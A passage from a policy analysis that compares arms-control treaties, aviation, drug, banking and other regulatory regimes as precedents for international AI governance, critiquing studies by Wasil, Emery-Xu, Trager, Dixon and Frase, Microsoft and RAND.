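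| Core powers | Inspects sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | No inspections; members pass national laws and file yearly reports on laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants |
| Governance structure | A board of 35 states, with 13 seats for those advanced in nuclear technology and 22 filled by election | A review conference every five years, annual meetings and a very small support staff |
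| Non-compliance | Iran's secret program, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 | The Soviet Biopreparat program of 1973 to 1991, which defectors exposed from 1989 |

An official drafting a treaty could choose powers from such a table, but the five arrangements have different purposes, and a power that works for one purpose may be useless for another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022) sorts arms control by the stage at which it applies. Non-proliferation keeps the underlying technology away from some states. A ban lets states have the technology but not the weapon, and an arms limit lets them have the weapon in restricted numbers. The IAEA's inspections serve non-proliferation, the chemical and biological conventions are bans, and START set limits.

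### How cheating came to light

Wasil and colleagues' main lesson is that verification is essential. They credit inspections with much of the success of the IAEA and the OPCW, and blame the failure to detect Biopreparat on a lack of inspections.

The bottom row of the table supports this lesson less than it seems to. Outsiders exposed both the Soviet and Iranian programs, even though IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iran's declared sites all along. The inspectors mattered more after the tip, when they found and reported breaches in Iran and the Security Council imposed sanctions. That pressure led to a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits and closer inspection. When defectors described the Soviet program, the biological convention had no inspectors to send. So the two cases are better evidence that inspectors can test an accusation than that they can find a secret site. An AI agreement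 would probably also depend on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for leads.

The OPCW has the strongest formal powers of the five. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another at about 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse, though three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council can vote to stop it. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A table of powers does not show this, because it gives the same entry to a power whether it is used every week or never.

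Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the Security Council. Syria began to cooperate properly only after rebels overthrew its government in December 2024.

The START treaties relied on the United States and Russia inspecting each other. START I let each country station inspectors around the clock at certain sites in the other, where they could check any vehicle big enough to hide a treaty-limited item. New START, which took effect in 2011, used periodic visits and data exchanges. The visits stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could verify this through on-site inspections.

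New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, an August 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, and Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China.

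A question about non-compliance does not cover this kind of ending, because a country breaks no rule by letting a treaty expire or by leaving with proper notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, in 2002, and the Iran deal in 2018, while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying. Russia has used the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule to block updates to the control lists, and the other members have no procedure for expelling Russia. A treaty designer who studied only violations would prepare for secret training runs but not for the withdrawal of a leading power.

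### What Wasil and colleagues took from the five

The summary of the study lists five lessons, and the main text adds a sixth. Besides verification, they are:

- Agreements give extra seats or powers to the most advanced states while also reserving places for each region.
- They have to balance openness against commercial and state secrets.
- They have to adapt as technology changes, which requires expert staff.
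- They attract members by sharing benefits, such as help with peaceful nuclear energy.
- They usually depend on somebody else, often the Security Council, for enforcement.

Fixed questions can miss side effects, as the lesson on sharing benefits shows. Vermeer concluded that Atoms for Peace, the best-known benefit-sharing program, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues did not include a question about side effects, so their IAEA entry lists benefit sharing as an incentive but omits this probable effect.

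The lesson on openness rests partly on the United States' rejection in 2001 of a protocol that would have added checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues explain the rejection in two ways. In their lessons, they write that the United States feared exposing proprietary information. In their account of the convention, they write that it thought the protocol would not catch violators, and they quote Ambassador Mahley's complaint that a state could still hide work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials made both arguments at the time. The two explanations imply opposite remedies for AI. If inspections reveal too much, designers need methods that disclose less, such as chips that report only certain facts, but if they reveal too little, inspectors need to see more.

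### The Oxford claim about military restraint

An AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China, so the most relevant precedents are those in which the strongest states restrained themselves. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) looked for such precedents among arms treaties signed since 1868 and found no clear case in which major powers held back a powerful military technology that they could not readily replace with another. Their paper, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, is listed among the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's publications.

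They test this on three treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that could harm the side that used them and were a weaker deterrent than nuclear weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where the superpowers had little use for them. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once those defences began to look workable.

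Emery-Xu and colleagues do not apply the same test to the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, so the table below adds them to the other agreements discussed here.

| Agreement | What the leading powers gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No fixed number of weapons | Their nuclear arsenals |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons, without inspections | Nuclear weapons |
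| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Similar missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft |
| START I, 1991 | Part of their long-range nuclear forces | Thousands of warheads |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | Some freedom to export | The goods themselves |

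Every row is consistent with the claim. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute START, which may look like an exception, to the diminishing value of extra warheads, and say it is unknown whether the incentive to take risks for more powerful AI will fade in the same way. Zaidi and Dafoe also noted the diminishing value of extra warheads.

Almost no case could have counted against the claim. The major powers have had nuclear weapons since 1945, so a defender of the claim can name a substitute for almost anything they give up. A defender can also say that what they gave up was not "powerful", as with missile defence. Only cases from before 1945 or cases involving nuclear weapons themselves can test the claim fairly, and there are very few of either.

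The best candidate for a counterexample is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Emery-Xu and colleagues list in their appendix but do not discuss. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battle fleets, and the three largest navies scrapped many ships. The treaty also capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 16 inches, so it restricted development as well as numbers. It lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave. Aircraft carriers eventually replaced battleships, but few admirals expected that in 1922, and the treaty limited carriers too. Rivals could also count battleships easily, and large data centers are easier to count than germs or algorithms.

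Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim that there is no precedent for invasive monitoring of the great powers is less convincing. Soviet and American inspectors worked at the gates of each other's missile plants for years. For START I and New START, the appendix lists only "national technical means", which are mainly satellites, although both treaties also provided for on-site inspections. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both under OPCW monitoring. However, the weapons that great powers have allowed others to inspect intrusively have nearly always been ones they could do without.

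This also fits *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues more generally that states resist limits on weapons of high military value, but that even partly successful agreements can reduce suffering and the risk of war.

### Restraint with and without a treaty

Wasil and colleagues' questions cover which powers an agreement created and how members responded to cheating, but not what members would have done without it. In several cases, countries showed restraint before a treaty existed or without one. Nixon gave up American biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Congress ordered the destruction of older chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the armed forces still planned to build a newer type. In late 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals of thousands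 of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty. Agreements may still have made such choices harder to reverse.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has an impressive record, but it is hard to tell how much of it the treaty caused. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), almost every state without nuclear weapons joined and then did not develop them, while four states that stayed out or left did. But governments that wanted a bomb had good reason not to join, so members and non-members differed from the start. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation* also describes other pressures. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States renewed its promises to protect allies that went without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies, and exporters tightened their controls. The treaty, NATO and fear of Moscow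 could each explain why West Germany never built a bomb.

A better test would be to follow similar states that joined at different times, or to observe what happens when an agreement ends. The expiry of New START makes the second possible. If the US and Russian arsenals both grow soon, that will be some evidence that the treaty's limits had been holding them down. However, growth in China's arsenal could also explain the increase, and without inspections the warhead counts will be less certain.

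Writers on AI have built on the nuclear and chemical systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. That fairly describes their powers but gives little indication of how much restraint they caused. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that advanced chips, like nuclear material, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain, but warns that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

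### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, a co-author of the Oxford claim, had a year earlier led a proposal that leaves military AI out. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest an International AI Organization that would certify whether each country regulates its own AI companies properly. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft. They assembled the design from three bodies that set rules for international industries:

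| Body | Features used in the proposal |
|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Audits of each state's oversight of aviation, which other states back by restricting airlines from countries that fall short |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Audits of states, with penalties at foreign ports and enforcement written into members' own laws |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering | Ratings of whether a state's rules work in practice, and public "grey" and "black" lists of weak performers |

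In one version of the scheme, a certified country would license companies that train large models, data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and each model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Under the earlier assumptions about the H100, a training run of that size would cost about $1.4 million, so by 2026 the threshold would cover many ordinary projects. Trager and colleagues expected that it would need adjusting.

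Domestic regulators, rather than foreign inspectors, would deal with the companies, which should make leaks of trade secrets to rival states less likely. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries specialised chips. A stronger version would make imposing these trade restrictions a condition of certification. States would normally rather leave others to punish violators, but under this rule a state that failed to punish them would risk its own access to the market. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could break down if a few large markets left.

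Aviation provides fairly good evidence that such pressure can change a government's behaviour. In May 2021, the United States downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding American routes. Mexico amended its aviation law and regained its earlier rating in September 2023. Because these events followed each other closely, the cause of the change is easier to trace than under most arms treaties.

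Doing the same with AI would be harder. An airliner has a nationality and has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control and that export rules would have to develop further.

They also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those on trade and finance were the exception. But governments may comply with trade treaties because they want the trade, so the finding does not show that a safety treaty with a trade penalty would work as well. Hoffman and colleagues did identify enforcement as the one design choice that might help treaties in other fields.

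### Three ways to learn about accidents

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a CSET brief, Dixon and Frase (2024) compared how the United States collects reports of accidents in healthcare, transportation and cybersecurity. For each sector, they examined the structure of reporting, how policy had developed and what the chosen approach had produced. They found only two databases that tried to collect AI incidents of every kind. Both databases relied on the public to submit news reports, but they classified harms differently.

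In healthcare, a mix of state rules and voluntary programs makes national figures hard to compile. In transportation, an independent board investigates serious accidents and recommends changes, while a separate regulator can order companies to report crashes. In cybersecurity, the government has moved towards compulsory reporting, and a 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours.

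Dixon and Frase recommend a hybrid system with three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other organisations and individuals could report voluntarily, and members of the public would have an easy way to report what they had seen. A common classification would make the reports comparable, and an independent agency would investigate the worst cases.

The most striking evidence cited for mandatory reporting comes from New York. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. Mandatory reporting probably did produce more reports, but the ratio exaggerates the effect because the voluntary system covered only deaths and serious harm, while New York's covered a broader list of events. A comparison of car crashes has a similar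 problem. Regulators investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021. After they made reporting mandatory, they recorded 522 in under two years. But the earlier figure counts investigations rather than reports, and more cars had the technology by the later period.

It is less clear that the reports made patients safer. New York issued new protocols in 2001, and operations on the wrong patient or body part fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. Both years came after the new protocols. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a fall at least that large about one time in seven.

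Dixon and Frase also appear to have misread one of their figures on voluntary reporting. They write that only 103 providers had registered with a federal patient safety program, out of 6,129 hospitals. But the program registers organisations that collect reports from many hospitals, and a 2019 government survey found that more than half of general hospitals worked with one.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary system that Dixon and Frase mention only briefly, receives tens of thousands of reports a year from pilots, controllers and other aviation staff. NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses these design choices, including whether a regulator or another agency should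 receive the reports, and how to collect near misses. Without similar protection, an engineer at an AI company who saw a model nearly cause harm would have little reason to report it voluntarily.

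## Chapters by outside experts, commissioned by Microsoft and others

A specialist in patient safety would probably have caught Dixon and Frase's mistake about hospitals. Some sponsors try to prevent such errors by asking specialists to write about their own fields, but then write the general lessons themselves. A busy official is most likely to read those lessons, which are backed by the sponsor's reputation but not the experts'.

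In both of its programs, Microsoft published the experts' chapters along with its own conclusions, so readers can check the conclusions against the chapters.

### The 2024 book on international institutions

In 2023 Microsoft set out to learn how the institutions that people often proposed as models for governing AI worked. It found experts through research and colleagues' referrals, brought them to its Redmond campus that October for a one-day workshop, and asked them to write chapters. Microsoft published the chapters in *Global Governance* in May 2024. Julia Morse, a political scientist, wrote an overview of international governance, and the other experts covered particular institutions.

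| Institution | Authors | Functions that Microsoft emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz | Setting standards that states enforce at home |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Christopher Llewellyn Smith | Giving researchers access to resources |
| IAEA | Trevor Findlay | Monitoring nuclear risks, setting safety standards, giving technical help |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona | Building scientific consensus |
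| Financial bodies, including FATF, the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Christina Parajon Skinner | Setting standards and monitoring financial risks |

The Basel Committee agrees on rules for how much capital banks should hold. The Financial Stability Board, founded in 2009, looks for threats to the financial system as a whole.

Some authors had helped to run the institutions they described. Llewellyn Smith was a former head of CERN, and Sokona was a vice-chair of the IPCC. Insiders know how an institution works, but they may judge it too favorably. When Microsoft announced the book, however, it reported that Liverman and Sokona had discussed both the drawbacks and benefits of the IPCC's link to the United Nations. Findlay had pointed out that the nuclear industry had little involvement in the IAEA until recently.

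Microsoft concluded that people should worry less about which institution to copy and more about which functions AI governance needs. It named four: managing global risks, setting standards, building scientific consensus and widening access to the resources for AI research. These functions are meant to get countries to act together on the gravest risks (such as AI that helps people make biological weapons), to make national rules compatible, and to let people everywhere share in AI's benefits.

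Considering an institution's functions separately avoids some bad arguments. Horowitz and Kahn's case against an "IAEA for AI" is much weaker against a proposal to borrow only the agency's way of writing safety standards. But borrowing one function at a time may leave out the power that made an institution effective. Microsoft's four functions do not include enforcement, although the company writes elsewhere in the book that consistent enforcement is critical. Without something like the IAEA's reports to the Security Council or FATF's public lists, compliance with standards depends mostly on goodwill.

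The book's layout also favours the sponsor. Microsoft's own chapter on frameworks and goals comes first and takes up 29 pages, while the longest chapter on an institution, about the IPCC, takes up 13. Most readers will therefore read Microsoft's lessons before the evidence for them.

### Aviation standards and climate science as models

Heffernan and Schwartz, experts in aviation law, explain that government and industry experts write ICAO's standards together. Governments have a strong safety incentive to comply, and the downgrade of Mexico showed that they have a strong financial one too.

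AI policy can borrow only part of the aviation model, because ICAO works by auditing national regulators. The United States was already licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in the 1920s, about two decades before governments created ICAO, whereas few countries had an AI regulator with comparable powers when Microsoft published its book. The convention that founded ICAO lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies the organisation, so the model allows a good deal of national variation. That is encouraging for AI, because the United States, China and the European Union are unlikely to agree on everything.

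The IPCC assesses published research on climate change and does none of its own. Scientists write the assessments, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. Governments find it hard to disown conclusions that their delegates have accepted, but the process is slow and can soften the wording. The most recent full cycle of reports ran from 2015 to 2023, and an assessment of AI on that schedule would be out of date long before delegates approved it. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to serve a similar function, but asked it for a report every year.

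Microsoft also concludes more generally from the experts that treaties were easier to make after the Second World War than they are now. It expects AI governance to come from a web of overlapping institutions, some formal and some informal. This prediction is not obviously self-serving, even though a technology company might well prefer informal codes to treaties, because informal bodies can be strict. FATF, which Morse has studied, has no founding treaty but can put severe pressure on governments. Microsoft says little about how informal bodies manage to be strict.

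### Testing in eight fields

Feedback on the book helped lead Microsoft to a narrower subject. In December 2024, its Office of Responsible AI gathered experts to explain how their fields test products and judge risks. Amanda Craig Deckard, a senior director of public policy there, said the newly added fields all came from such feedback. This gave outsiders some influence over the choice of cases, although the people Microsoft talks to are not a random sample.

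Microsoft published its synthesis in June 2025 as *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, and gave the experts' chapters the same main title. It sorted the fields roughly as follows.

| Approach to testing | Field | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tests before sale or use | Civil aviation | Paul Alp |
| | Medical devices | Mateo Aboy and Timo Minssen |
| | Nuclear energy | Pablo Cantero and Gerónimo Poletto Antonacci |
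| | Pharmaceuticals | Daniel Benamouzig and Daniel Carpenter |
| Adaptive tests that inform decisions about risk | Cybersecurity | Stewart Baker |
| | Bank stress tests | Kathryn Judge |
| Tests suited to each use | Genome editing | Alta Charo and Andy Greenfield |
| | Nanoscience | Jennifer Dionne |

Microsoft's main finding is that every testing system trades off aims such as safety, efficiency and innovation. It adds that early design choices are hard to scale down or undo, and that the risks of a general-purpose technology are easier to judge once it is clear how the technology will be used. It also calls for rigor (defining exactly what a test measures and why), standardization (agreeing on how to run it) and interpretability (ensuring that the people who use a result understand what it implies and where it might mislead them).

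Hardly anyone would dispute these points in general terms, but their value depends on how well they reflect what the experts know. The chapters and interviews are sometimes more demanding than the synthesis.

### Who sets the standard for an aircraft

According to Alp, manufacturers test aircraft for four purposes. Tests help engineers develop a design, check that it works and is robust, and show a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, that it meets the legal standards. Once an aircraft leaves the factory, further tests confirm that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

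The American rule on evacuation shows how precise such a standard can be. The maker of a large airliner must show that a full load of passengers and crew could reach the ground within 90 seconds, using no more than half of the emergency exits. The rule requires a live demonstration, but the regulator can accept a combination of analysis and testing that gives equivalent data. Alp writes that manufacturers across aviation can likewise show compliance through analysis, inspection, earlier findings or the architecture of a system, though testing remains central.

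This strongly supports Microsoft's call for standardization. An evaluator who reports that an AI model gave dangerous answers to 3 per cent of a set of questions has no equivalent of the 90-second limit to compare that result with. Even with a better measuring method, somebody has to decide what result is good enough.

In aviation, regulators make that decision. Alp writes that the regulations "fundamentally define the nature of aircraft products" and the processes for creating them. Microsoft's 2024 book cites civil aviation as one of its models, but for AI it puts industry standards and specifications first, and domestic regulation and international governance build on them. Industry bodies write many technical standards for aircraft, and regulators often accept them as a way to comply. But the law sets the requirement that the standards have to meet, and a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner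 just because the industry agrees that the design is safe. Alp's chapter therefore supports a stronger role for the regulator than Microsoft took from aviation the year before.

### What a failed stress test leads to

A bank stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a bad recession. Judge explains that the regulator usually writes the scenario, which might include a jump in unemployment and large falls in asset prices. The bank supplies its data, and the regulator uses its own model to estimate how the bank would fare. A bank that would end up too weak generally has to build capital by limiting dividends or share buybacks.

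American regulators ran the original tests in early 2009, during the worst financial crisis in decades. They could be tough because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to support any bank that failed the test and could not raise enough money privately. Judge considers this support critical because regulators hesitate to run a public test that might start a panic unless they can contain one. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Governor Michael Barr likewise said that the government's backstop had been very important to the first test's success.

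The outcome fits this explanation. The regulators found that ten of the 19 banks they tested needed about $75 billion more capital in total, and nearly all of the ten raised it without further government money. European regulators, who had no comparable common fund for banks, tested 91 in 2010 and failed only seven. The two largest Irish banks passed, but within months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The two tests also differed in other ways, such as how they treated government debt, but the contrast is some evidence that regulators test more honestly when they can deal with the problems they find.

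Microsoft places stress tests among the adaptive systems, in which testing may give useful information about risk "rather than primarily serve as a trigger for regulatory enforcement". That poorly describes the process Judge sets out, in which a bad result usually requires a bank to keep money it would otherwise have paid to its shareholders. "Adaptive" is a fair word for the test scenarios, though, since they change from year to year.

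The synthesis also leaves out the backstop, which may be the most useful part of the banking case for AI. A government institute might find a dangerous capability in a model that millions of people already use. If officials can only keep quiet or take the model away from everyone, they have a reason not to look very hard. They would be freer to run severe tests if they had already prepared a less drastic response, such as restricting the dangerous function while the developer repaired it. The American order of June 2026 shows the problem, since Anthropic could comply only by switching off its two best models for all of its customers.

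### Drug trials and the power to refuse

Benamouzig and Carpenter describe drug regulation as "approval regulation", in which the state demands a minimum of experiments and can refuse to let a company sell the product if the results are poor. They attribute the system to scientific innovation, demand for information about products, and political pressure after critical episodes. In the United States, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that drugs work.

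In an interview for Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Carpenter explained the usual sequence of drug trials. Researchers first give the drug to people without the disease, mainly to look for toxic effects. They then try it on patients, often with a comparison group, to learn more about safety and get some idea of whether it works. Finally, large randomised trials test its effectiveness more directly. Drug companies run and pay for the trials, although many people think the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. The trials also establish the dose, how to give the drug and which side effects doctors should watch for, so the FDA approves a drug for a particular use, with instructions for that use.

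Carpenter calls the FDA a "veto player" because it controls entry to the market. He thinks that without this veto, companies would run fewer randomised trials and the evidence would probably be less rigorous. Patients and doctors cannot easily tell from experience whether a medicine works, so the rules give them confidence they could not get for themselves. When asked what he would change about regulation, Carpenter said he would like people to think less about speed versus safety and more about confidence.

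Carpenter's answer is at odds with Microsoft's main finding. The synthesis describes strict testing before sale as offering strong assurance of safety, but costing money and reducing flexibility. If Carpenter is right, that calculation leaves out part of the benefit, because the power to refuse approval also produces knowledge that companies, doctors and investors use. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a similar argument. Craig Deckard came closer to Carpenter's view in the last episode of the podcast, where she credited him with the point that trials test effectiveness and build confidence in the right dose, but she did not connect this with the power to refuse approval.

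However, *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper by Carpenter and Carson Ezell, argues that approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas it is hard to define the AI product that a regulator would approve. Carpenter (2024) also points to deep uncertainty about the harms, to which nobody can assign sensible probabilities, and to the possibility that risks could spread from one place to another. Microsoft's synthesis would have been more useful if it had included both Carpenter's point that a regulator's veto can generate evidence and his point that the regulator has to know what it is vetoing.

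### Whether early choices can be undone

Microsoft credits Baker with the idea that early design choices reflect the "DNA" of their historical moment. He was the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, when the agency was defending its controls on encryption. The "export-grade" option that outlived those controls illustrates his idea well.

The drug case fits less well. Carpenter said the FDA had partly deregulated over the past 20 years, especially for innovative treatments of deadly diseases. For example, it sometimes approves a cancer drug because tumours shrink, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. The FDA has kept its basic veto since 1938, but the amount of evidence it requires for approval has changed a great deal. A government that began with strict tests for AI could probably relax some of them later, as the FDA did.

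Loose early regulatory choices can last as long as strict ones. Software companies have mostly sold their products without prior approval, and the industry has come to rely on finding faults after release. Independent researchers report security flaws to the maker, and some makers pay them for it. In the finale of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Craig Deckard suggested that these practices may have developed because there was less emphasis on testing software before release. The synthesis warns of the danger of starting with too much regulation, because early choices are difficult to "scale down". The history of software suggests that it can also be hard for a government to add requirements to an industry that has grown up without them.

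Carpenter is open to faster approvals based on smaller trials and early signs such as tumour size, but said there then has to be "some degree of follow-up" once patients are using the drug. The synthesis mentions only a potential trade-off between testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Craig Deckard said in the podcast that companies do not always monitor a drug after approval, even where the law requires it, because regulators have few resources and the incentives favour the stage before approval. A 2022 review by the US health department's inspector general supports her claim, finding that about a third of the unfinished follow-up trials for drugs with accelerated approval had missed their original completion dates.

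In his interview, Minssen said strict testing suits medical devices that keep people alive or stay inside the body, but only where authorities have the money and staff to enforce the rules. He also said that trials of a high-risk device can take years and cost millions of dollars, which is hard on small companies, and that patients can suffer when a useful technology reaches them late. A government could adopt FDA-style requirements for AI in a single law, but hiring enough people who can judge the results would take much longer.

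### Genome editing and risk in a specific use

Charo and Greenfield trace modern genome editing to a 2012 paper by Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues on the programmable enzyme Cas9. People's responses to genome editing depended partly on how they understood it. Some saw crop editing as a continuation of traditional breeding, while others saw it as a new biotechnology and asked whose interests it would serve.

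These descriptions affected how edited plants were regulated. In March 2018 the US Department of Agriculture said it did not plan to regulate edited plants that breeders could have produced by traditional methods. That July the European Union's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the much stricter law on genetically modified organisms. Developers using the same method on the same crop could face very different amounts of testing in the US and the EU. Microsoft left the influence of framing out of its synthesis, although AI has the same problem. Officials who think of a model as ordinary software will tend to ask for less testing than those who think of it as a new kind of worker or weapon.

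Microsoft took up Charo's advice to regulate applications of a technology rather than the technology itself. According to Microsoft Research (2025), she also distinguished hazards from risks. A hazard is something that could cause harm, while the risk depends on how likely and how severe that harm would be in practice. An enzyme that cuts the wrong stretch of DNA is a hazard wherever people use it, but the risk varies. A plant breeder can throw away a damaged seedling, but a patient could develop cancer, and a child born from an edited embryo could pass the error on. Craig Deckard described similar variation in Dionne's chapter on nanotechnology, where people's exposure to tiny particles depends on whether a company puts them in medicines, electronics or building materials.

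The summary closely matches its experts' views on this point, but their advice is difficult to apply to AI. A company that wants to treat patients with edited cells must seek a regulator's approval for that particular treatment, while someone using a general AI model can switch from one use to another without permission. Testing each application works well for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but when a capability is available to every user of a model, the regulator also has to test the model itself.

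Microsoft accepts this. The synthesis calls for testing both AI models and the systems people build with them, and Craig Deckard said in the podcast that both were "certainly" necessary. She thought testing complete systems had received less attention and had fewer established methods.

### Microsoft's interest and what it did with the findings

The choice of fields shows no sign that the program favours light regulation, although Microsoft would benefit from a version of history that did. Half of the eight fields have strict testing before use, and a company looking for arguments against regulation would be unlikely to start with drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors.

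The synthesis gives some reason for suspicion. It omits the veto's role in producing evidence and the public money behind the 2009 stress tests, both of which would strengthen the case for a powerful regulator. But it also omits Minssen's warning that delays can harm patients and Carpenter's doubts about licensing AI models. A short web article has to leave out most of eight chapters, so these gaps do not show intent. Its treatment of stress tests is a more serious fault because it misdescribes the field in a way that suits a company facing regulation. Overall, the evidence suggests a mild slant in emphasis, which an official can correct for by reading the chapters.

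Microsoft promoted the findings through its podcast in June and July 2025. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025) lists interviews about genome editing, drugs, medical devices and cybersecurity, each followed by a Microsoft employee's thoughts on what the field meant for AI. The cybersecurity guest was Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rather than Baker, who wrote the chapter. Aviation and banking, where the chapters describe regulators as having especially strong powers, had no episodes of their own.

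Microsoft's white paper *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, published in August 2025, within about eight months of the program's start, combines lessons from the eight chapters with a survey of current work on AI testing and recommendations for policymakers. Microsoft says the work helped shape its own governance of AI and its contributions to policy debates, but gives no example of a decision that changed. Craig Deckard said she would next like to study what information developers, their customers and the public should share about tests.

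### Commissioned papers on the race to AGI

Microsoft gave each field to a different author or pair of authors, so its experts had little chance to disagree about the same history. When the company reports that experts from all eight fields recognised trade-offs, it is summarising eight separate answers to a question it had asked. RAND and Perry World House, a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, made disagreement easier to see by commissioning five papers on a single subject, the race between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people.

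The editors published the papers as Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They edited the papers only lightly and did not ask the authors to use a common definition of AGI. Michael Horowitz, one of the editors, had argued against using nuclear non-proliferation as a framework for AI. RAND's share of the funding came from its own operations and from donors including Open Philanthropy.

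Two of the papers depend heavily on nuclear history. In one, the political scientist James Fearon starts from the idea of the nuclear revolution, that countries able to destroy each other even after suffering an attack cannot safely fight a major war. He thinks AGI is unlikely to end this situation by letting one country find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, as some people fear. Such an attack would be extremely complex, the attacker could never test it realistically, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, isolated computers and other ways to deliver its weapons. He also doubts that AGI could provide a perfect defence. He worries more that it will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

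The history since 1945 supports Fearon's main point, because nuclear powers have repeatedly avoided full-scale war with each other. It gives less reason to think their weapons are safe from attack. During the Cold War, the US Navy could often track Soviet missile submarines that were supposed to be hidden. Better sensors and analysis could again make such weapons easier to find, although an attacker would still have to find nearly all of them at the same time.

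Karl Mueller points out a different weakness. A country might attack a rival's AGI project because it wrongly fears that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Miles Brundage gives a similar warning. Such a mistake is plausible, because American officials badly misjudged how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Fearon could therefore be right about the technology, and leaders could still start the war he considers irrational.

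Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare AI with nuclear technology to explain why ordinary arms control would be difficult for AI. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and fairly few economic uses, so inspectors can monitor it without seeing much else. Military and civilian AI are often identical, and AI is used in so many activities that adequate inspections would expose a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" of arms control. It resembles the inspection dilemma of 1946 that Zaidi and Dafoe describe, but AI's wide civilian use makes the problem considerably worse.

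They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would join because members could sell to governments at higher prices and keep access to valuable markets. The editors call the idea "powerful and novel", but a government that wants to hide a military system has a strong incentive to run it on ordinary hardware without a watermark, and the cartel would need some way to detect this. Unlike the export cartel that Horowitz and Kahn criticised, this one would enforce labels and standards instead of denying supplies. Capable open-weight models from non-members could still undermine it.

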